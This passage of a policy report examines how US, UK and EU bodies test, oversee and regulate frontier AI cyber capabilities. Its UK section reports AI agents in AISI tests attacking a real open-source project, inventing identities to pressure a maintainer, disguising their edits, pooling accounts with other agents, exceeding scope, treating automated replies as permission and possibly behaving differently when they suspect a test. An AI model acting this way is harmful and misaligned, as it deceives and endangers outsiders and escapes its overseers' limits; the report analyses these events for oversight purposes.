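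NIST plans to go further by updating its main guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also plans work on logging and on how organisations share information about AI incidents. These are ordinary tasks for a standards body, and NIST has the expertise for them. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in the May workshop. Unlike the August framework, the October guidance is public, so outsiders can find its mistakes.

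### The White House accord

While the agencies were writing advice, decisions about developers were moving to the president's circle. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so no agency can use it to fine a company that fails to appoint an auditor.

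Officials could still hold a broken promise against a company, for instance when deciding whether to trust its safeguards or buy its products. The companies also have a reason to keep the promise, because a visible failure would strengthen the case for a law.

The accord might lead to a more permanent body. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the government and other interested parties take part.

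### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial-markets regulator, and has pointed to its methods as a model for AI. His current job is to coordinate the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so it is unusual for him to lead what DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* as broad domestic discussions of technology and the economy.

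The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. Hindustan Times reports, from accounts of the charter, that the group must coordinate with several departments and write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harms of overregulation. The report goes to Trump and his chief of staff. If the White House doesn't publish it, Congress and the public may have to rely on leaks, as they did with the August framework.

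The task force has 120 days. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) counts them from its first meeting on 15 October, when it adopted its charter. That puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. If the count starts from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the deadline is 1 February.

At that meeting the group agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for what they do. The study could supply technical expertise that the group's leaders lack, but the advisers will have little time. If they deliver it in mid-January, for example, they will have had three months, and the task force will have only a few weeks to turn their findings into recommendations.

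Democrats questioned whether the task force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. She was right about its mandate, since the task force advises the president and has no power of its own over companies. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue companies for deceptive practices, but the task force cannot.

### A duty to report

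The task force's leaders talked as if they had such power. They said developers must disclose incidents immediately and warned that they would not tolerate delays. Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. He said officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected and to prevent a repeat. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

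No statute that the officials cited requires a developer to report every control incident. The charter asks the group to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, which suggests that the administration knows the law doesn't yet require this. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. According to a White House account that Stan relays, its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

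A request from these officials may still work, as the request to OpenAI in June did. But incidents are harder to police informally than releases, because releases are public, while an agent's activity on a government website may be known only to the company's own engineers, if they noticed it. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties, would at least make it risky for companies to stay silent. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, so a federal duty would not be an entirely new burden.

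### Where CISA, ONCD and OSTP stand

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross co-leads the working group on the White House accord with Clayton, so ONCD will help decide what the companies' promises mean in practice. But he isn't one of the task force's four leaders, and the intelligence director now outranks him on a subject ONCD had been handling since Mythos.

OSTP's role is less clear. It has no task of its own in the accounts of the first meeting, but the risk study will probably involve the office because its director advises the president on science and technology.

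CISA has the weakest position of the three. None of the leaders comes from CISA or the Department of Homeland Security, although the group must consult the department, among others. Michael, at the Pentagon, got the job of designing an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The public accounts include no reason for this. The choice is odd because CISA already receives reports of cyber incidents, is responsible for defending civilian agencies and has working relationships with the utilities and hospitals that an agent might hit next. CISA's staff cuts may have counted against it, but the White House could have given it more people.

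The choice could also create a confusing number of places to report an incident. After an agent broke into a hospital, a developer might have to notify the hospital and send a legally required report to CISA. It might then send voluntary reports to CAISI and the NSA, and another report to Michael's system. The agencies could avoid most of this duplication by agreeing on a single form and sharing it.

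Getting candid reports may be harder. A useful report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to write as little as possible, particularly after California's suit against OpenAI.

Anthropic also has reason to hesitate because in November it was still in court with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Under the task force's plan, when Anthropic's models disobeyed instructions, the company would send detailed reports to a system designed by a Pentagon official. Anthropic would have much less reason to hold back if the reports went to CISA first and the law barred the Pentagon from using them in that dispute.

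## The United Kingdom: a published testing programme without power over release

Britain's two main bodies for dealing with frontier AI and hacking are UK AISI, which tests the models, and the NCSC, which advises organisations on defence. Neither can stop a release. Since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, AISI has been the main public source of government test results on American models. That summer it also had to publish an account of agents that targeted real people during one of its tests.

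### A tester and an adviser

The British government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after its AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle explained in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the staff were scientists who should not be deciding what counted as bias or free speech. He wanted them to study serious risks, including how models could help people carry out cyber-attacks, and to build on the NCSC's expertise.

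AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ. They work closely together: the NCSC helped review the security design of AISI's hardest test network, and the two have published joint advice on using AI for defence. In autumn 2025 GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became AISI's interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete now runs AISI.

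Britain avoids much of the conflict of interest that the NSA's director faces as both judge and user of the models, because it leaves the testing to a civilian department. But the NSA's British counterparts got access to Mythos Preview through AISI, so a developer that gives AISI a model to test may also be giving an intelligence agency access to it.

### Access by agreement

AISI has no statutory right to see a model. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as Reuters noted in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It passes its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. Unlike a regulator, AISI does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

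Developers benefit from cooperating. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI credits "real-world security improvements" to its agreements with the two institutes, which also led to the fixes in ChatGPT Agent. AISI has measured some improvement too. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

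AISI also has a much larger budget than CAISI, roughly $80 million a year if the comparison in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) is right. This budget allows AISI to spend months building a single test. AISI had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, and in 2025 Kyle described its team as the largest in any government working on AI capabilities and risks.

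### How a cyber range works

AISI's simpler hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, each testing a particular skill. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real attacker has to combine many skills across several machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack.

One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model writes a command, software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. For example, an early scan might reveal a file server, and a document on that server might contain the password to an employee's account.

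Each attempt ends when the agent controls the network or uses up its budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI records how many steps the agent completed, so it can tell an attempt that failed at step 30 from one that failed at step 3.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. GPT-5.5 was the second model to take over the whole network.

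In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment.

With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six completions could be luck. A model that succeeds 45% of the time on average would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

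The Last Ones also lacks active defenders and much of the security software that companies use. A bank's security team might notice an agent trying thousands of passwords a minute and cut it off, though the test doesn't penalise this behaviour. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. But the test may have understated the model's ability, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit.

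### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December it announced that two had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

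Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route through the network for the agent to find. It also has much better defences, including encrypted internal traffic, a separate machine for administrators' most sensitive work, and software that detects attacks on individual computers. The agents had to find their own way to the administrator's credentials for the research network. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

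Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, an attacker could afford to repeat such an attack against many companies, if it worked on them.

It might not, for several reasons. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and had to turn off one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials, which did not work well in the simulation. No human security team was watching. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. Zero Energy also has no cloud services, which most real companies rely on.

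These differences are large, and some made the test easier than AISI intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same range every time, so the newer models are better at this kind of attack.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public two weeks before AISI published the results. It responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair answer about ordinary users, but less reassuring about anyone who gets past the safeguards, as AISI's staff repeatedly did with GPT-5.6.

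### The agents that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI compared a new range with an existing one. It ran seven models through 122 attempts with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but they were supposed to attack only the simulated networks.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

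That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install or build on. It chose a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and researched its maintainers. It then proposed a malicious change and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

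Agents also sent people messages and files intended to make them or their AI coding tools run malicious code. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

The maintainer refused the malicious change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of its sandbox. It is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were still in a simulation. But it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped them.

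AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against outsiders. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July, and only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

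AISI had some warning. Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July that AI agents had broken into its systems, and on 21 July AISI wrote that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that cheats in a simulation may also ignore its boundaries. AISI conceded that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

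### Who answers for a government tester

AISI is part of a government department, so ministers answer to Parliament for what it does, and a parliamentary committee can question its director. AISI gave Parliament much to ask about by publishing its account of the problem on 4 August, a week after discovering it. By comparison, the Australian government learned 84 days after the event that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal.

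Legal responsibility is less clear. Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, is aimed at people who know they are gaining unauthorised access, and nobody at AISI appears to have known what the agents were doing. If the malicious code had got into the project and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital might have sued the department for negligence. It would have had to prove that AISI owed it a duty of care, which could be difficult when the two had never dealt with each other.

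AISI should bear most of the responsibility for any harm its test causes outside the test environment, because the body that sets up a test is best placed to contain it. AISI had chosen to switch off the classifiers and open the internet connection, and OpenAI pointed out that the agents had received no explicit instructions on how they could use the connection. The developers could share the blame, since they trained models that would deceive people. In October the US intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told developers that they were responsible for what their products did, but that rule would be too simple here.

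Before publishing, AISI told GitHub what had happened. They removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the two were still working out its scope in August. A review whose scope AISI helps to set is useful but can't replace an investigation by a body that can demand documents.

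AISI promised to control internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that could block an agent's actions as they happened. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. Anthropic also planned to assess the transcripts, according to its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*.

The government said in October that it would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to support the people affected, as The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us*. Those procedures should also cover the government's own tests, because a maintainer who receives malicious code has the same problem whether the agent belongs to OpenAI or AISI.

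### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI applied lessons from earlier incidents when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release. This time the targets and the internet were simulated, but OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off. GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

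Astra used many of the same methods as the agents in July. It invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say clearly that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on targets outside that scope.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that leaves an agent running overnight with a similar automatic reply could have the same problem.

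These results complicate OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because a model may behave well in the situations its developer tests and badly in others, which is a good reason to have an outside tester design different ones. But AISI warned that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would attack real software.

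No public evidence shows that the test delayed or restricted the release. OpenAI knew the findings when it released the model on 3 September, because it described them in the accompanying system card. OpenAI said it restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions because of the model's Critical rating on the company's own risk scale. It also introduced broad monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and AISI had suggested that monitoring might be needed in addition to the standard safeguards. The test may have strengthened the case for this monitoring, but OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

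AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Customers who began using Astra in early September could find the results in the system card, but Socket noted that OpenAI had left them out of its launch announcement.

### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the results a significant step up in capability and told organisations to reassess their defences. He also cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

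Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* lists Haigh's recommendations. He said organisations should disconnect systems that don't need the internet, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. He acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new.

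Few organisations can patch that quickly. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, which is still far longer than the NCSC recommends. Two government pilots had also used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, and WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government planned to extend the programme.

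The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Late that month, an attack took down some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who they were. The NCSC has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

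AISI can help defenders most by estimating how soon open-weight models will match the cyber capabilities of closed ones. In summer 2026 it found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, attackers will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, without OpenAI's safeguards, by the middle of 2027.

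### Washington's say over British access

In September 2026 ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report, describes the request as a change. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

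AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic told it that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so the company may have been following a general restriction rather than one aimed at AISI. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra.

ONCD had no more power to order this than to order a limited release of GPT-5.6. The request was also questionable on its merits, because AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 had led OpenAI to repair its safeguards before releasing the model to Americans. Keeping AISI out until the US review ends leaves less time for such repairs, which is a particular problem when the American tester has a much smaller budget.

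Ministers spent the following weeks negotiating with the US government and the developers. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, and he acknowledged that a country relying on "someone else's technology" could not count on continued access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

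### The case for a British law

The governing Labour Party promised in its election manifesto to bring in "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than a year after the election, it had yet to introduce a bill, a delay criticised in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, but the government's update on its AI plans that month did not list a bill for frontier models.

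The government said in October that it was examining stronger legal protections. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that developers should report incidents quickly. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI. But according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He hopes to agree an international compact when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027.

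The present arrangement has produced good tests and candid reports. AISI publishes results that embarrass developers, and it published an account of its own failure within a week. Around late July, while CAISI's publications were on hold, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A law could make the tests and reports worse if developers responded by giving AISI only what the law required. OpenAI let AISI see its safety monitor's private reasoning during the tests on GPT-5.6, but it might show less to a body that could block its products.

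The LabourList article proposes making AISI the regulator because it has the technical expertise. That would pose the greatest risk to cooperation, and AISI would have to enforce rules on containing agents soon after failing to contain its own. A narrower law could require developers to let AISI test a model before offering it in Britain, and leave decisions about release to someone else. Companies could then no longer end the testing when its results became inconvenient. They might release some models later in Britain, or not at all, but Britain is a large enough market that most would probably comply.

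That law could have required OpenAI to wait for AISI's results before selling GPT-6.2 Astra in Britain, but it could not have made Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1, which the company was not offering to anyone there.

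## The European Union: legal powers over models built elsewhere

The EU already has a law of the kind Britain is still considering. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission's AI Office demand information from a developer, evaluate a model, require changes, restrict the model on the European market and impose fines. But it was ENISA, an EU cybersecurity agency with no power over developers, that got one of Anthropic's Mythos models that September, five months after UK AISI first had one.

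### Which models the law reaches

According to European Commission guidance, the Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the same duties as Mistral, the French developer. But a developer that keeps a model off the EU market may have no duties to the AI Office for that model.

The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations, used in training. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion of these a second, would reach it in under 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

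This threshold is public, unlike the NSA's classified one, so a developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross it. But it is based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how well the model hacks. The Act makes up for this by requiring developers above the threshold to test what their models can do, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

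An open licence does not exempt a developer from these duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The White House's August framework excluded open-weight models. The European rule is more sensible, since nobody can recall such a model after release.

### Cyber offence in the code of practice

The Act describes systemic risk in general terms, and a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. The code lists "cyber offence" as a risk that developers must always assess, and describes it as helping with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the Act's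 requirements.

The European Commission lists the documents that developers send to the AI Office through a secure platform. The Act sets the deadline for the first, and the code sets the others:

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the threshold | Two weeks after the model meets it, or after the developer learns that it will |
| Safety and Security Framework, the company's general method for assessing and limiting risks | Five business days after the company confirms it |
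| Model Report, on one model's risks, tests and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office may accept a short delay |
| Serious incident report | Two days after the developer learns of its model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The Model Report can therefore arrive on the day of release, which would leave the AI Office no time to test the model's safeguards beforehand. UK AISI spent several rounds attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards before OpenAI released the model. The Act also does not require the office's approval for a release.

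The incident deadlines are much tighter than the American guidance of October, which calls for disclosure as early as feasible. But they start only when the developer finds out, so they would not have shortened the weeks when OpenAI did not know that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal.

### From a request to a withdrawal

If the AI Office suspects that a new model's safeguards against hacking requests are weak, it starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and a warning of possible fines.

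If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can ask for access through the developer's online interface or by deeper technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be only €3 million.

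This procedure would have given Anthropic the notice and explanation it lacked in June. A developer can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. But an exchange of letters with deadlines would take far too long if a model were already helping attackers, and withdrawing the model in Europe would not stop an attacker outside Europe from using it against a hospital in Lyon.

### The first requests

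The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the first requests for information in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date must be closer, since Euractiv reported the requests before the 29th.

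Virkkunen said the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, which a thief could run without its classifiers. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Because these questions concern company practices, the AI Office would need the Model Report or its own tests to learn how well a particular model hacks.

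It is unclear how many developers had to answer the questions on security, but the number is probably well below 30. A Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Arab 48 describes all of them as having been asked about safety, but Euractiv and Mondaq link the figure to a separate set of questions on copyright and training data. Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models had received the security questions, while others had not because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

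Accounts also differ on how binding the letters were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI products, the Act distinguishes simple requests from formal decisions, and a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer. Euractiv reports that developers of general-purpose models must answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not responding.

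By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some of which came from Chinese companies. It had not named the recipients or found that any had broken the law. Euractiv reported in the summer that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act's incident rules.

### What the cybersecurity agencies received

ENISA advises EU institutions and member states, supports cooperation between national response teams and helps prepare cybersecurity certification schemes. Defending networks remains mostly a national task. In Germany that task belongs to the BSI, the central authority for IT security, and in France to ANSSI, which is part of the prime minister's services. None of these three agencies enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

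In April, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, BSI president Claudia Plattner said her agency had learned how the model worked in a personal conversation with the developers but had not been able to test it, according to ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic*. She expected upheaval in how organisations handle software flaws, and wondered how long such powerful tools would be available on the open market. In October she called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* reports.

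The BSI answers to Germany's interior and digital ministries, according to dpa-AFX's *KI findet Schwachstellen*. German investigators and intelligence services also use software flaws in some of their work. Because the interior ministry is responsible for both the federal police and the BSI, it has a milder form of the NSA's conflict between keeping flaws secret and fixing them.

The Commission had less success at first. Swissinfo's *Anthropic expose les risques de son modèle d'IA Mythos* reports that it spoke with Anthropic in April to learn more about the model, and that no European company was among the initial testers. By 11 May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access. OpenAI had by then offered access to its cyber model. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that George Osborne, the former British finance minister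 who runs OpenAI's work with governments, had written to the Commission and the member states.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to be generous, because the Commission had said a month earlier that ChatGPT should come under the EU's rules for very large search engines. In the letter, Osborne promised defensive tools for "trusted actors", which could include the BSI and ANSSI, but iTnews does not report whether either agency received them.

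Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos Preview in late May, after a meeting with EU officials in San Francisco, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. Until then, AISI had been the only body outside the United States with access, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). If so, neither the BSI nor ANSSI had access in the model's first eight weeks. Little else is known about ANSSI's dealings with Anthropic, and accounts of the European talks mention only the Commission and ENISA.

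The offer left the terms open, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems. Info.sk describes that access as something Anthropic might receive in return. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* describes it as access "through Mythos", which makes more sense because if ENISA used a model on Anthropic's servers to scan the Commission's email system, the company might see both the code and the flaws.

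Talks over the type and extent of access lasted all summer, and the American export-control order complicated them. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that access came three months after Mythos 5's release to selected partners, while BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes five months of negotiation that began with Mythos Preview.

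ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra only a week after the model's release, Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. In October it was testing Mistral's models too. A spokesperson said the agency was particularly interested in how well the models could find, fix and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026), which gives no results.

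### Vulnerability reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

ENISA also has a role that does not depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to report to ENISA any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The law set this duty to begin on 11 September 2026, the day after the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5.

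A browser maker that learns criminals are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notification within 72 hours of finding out. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a platform run by ENISA and reach both the agency and a national response team. This reporting is mandatory, whereas companies can ignore Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse.

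The duty falls on the browser maker, not on the developer of an AI model that found the flaw. It also applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The two previously unknown Chrome flaws that Astra used in OpenAI's tests would not meet this condition, nor would most of the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own code. Manufacturers can report such flaws voluntarily.

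ENISA may therefore see a rise in attacks without learning whether the attackers used AI or, if they did, which model. It could still compare the reports with its own tests. If Mythos 5 easily found the kinds of flaws that attackers had begun to exploit, that would be some evidence that similar models were helping them.

### Whether legal power secured access

European bodies learned about Mythos later than AISI did, and there is no public sign that they learned more about its hacking ability. AISI published test results for Mythos Preview in April, when the BSI had received only a briefing and the Commission was still asking for information.

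This is weak evidence against the AI Act, because the AI Office could not enforce it until August. Even with enforcement powers, the office might have struggled to demand access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the model to a small group that included no European companies, and could have argued that it was not on the EU market. The Act may therefore not cover a limited release abroad, even though officials most want to examine a model when it is new.

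ENISA gained access 39 days after the powers took effect, but it is unclear whether the powers helped. Anthropic had made its offer in May, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" for the result. However, Anthropic knew throughout the talks that enforcement would begin in August, so the law may have had some influence that neither side mentioned.

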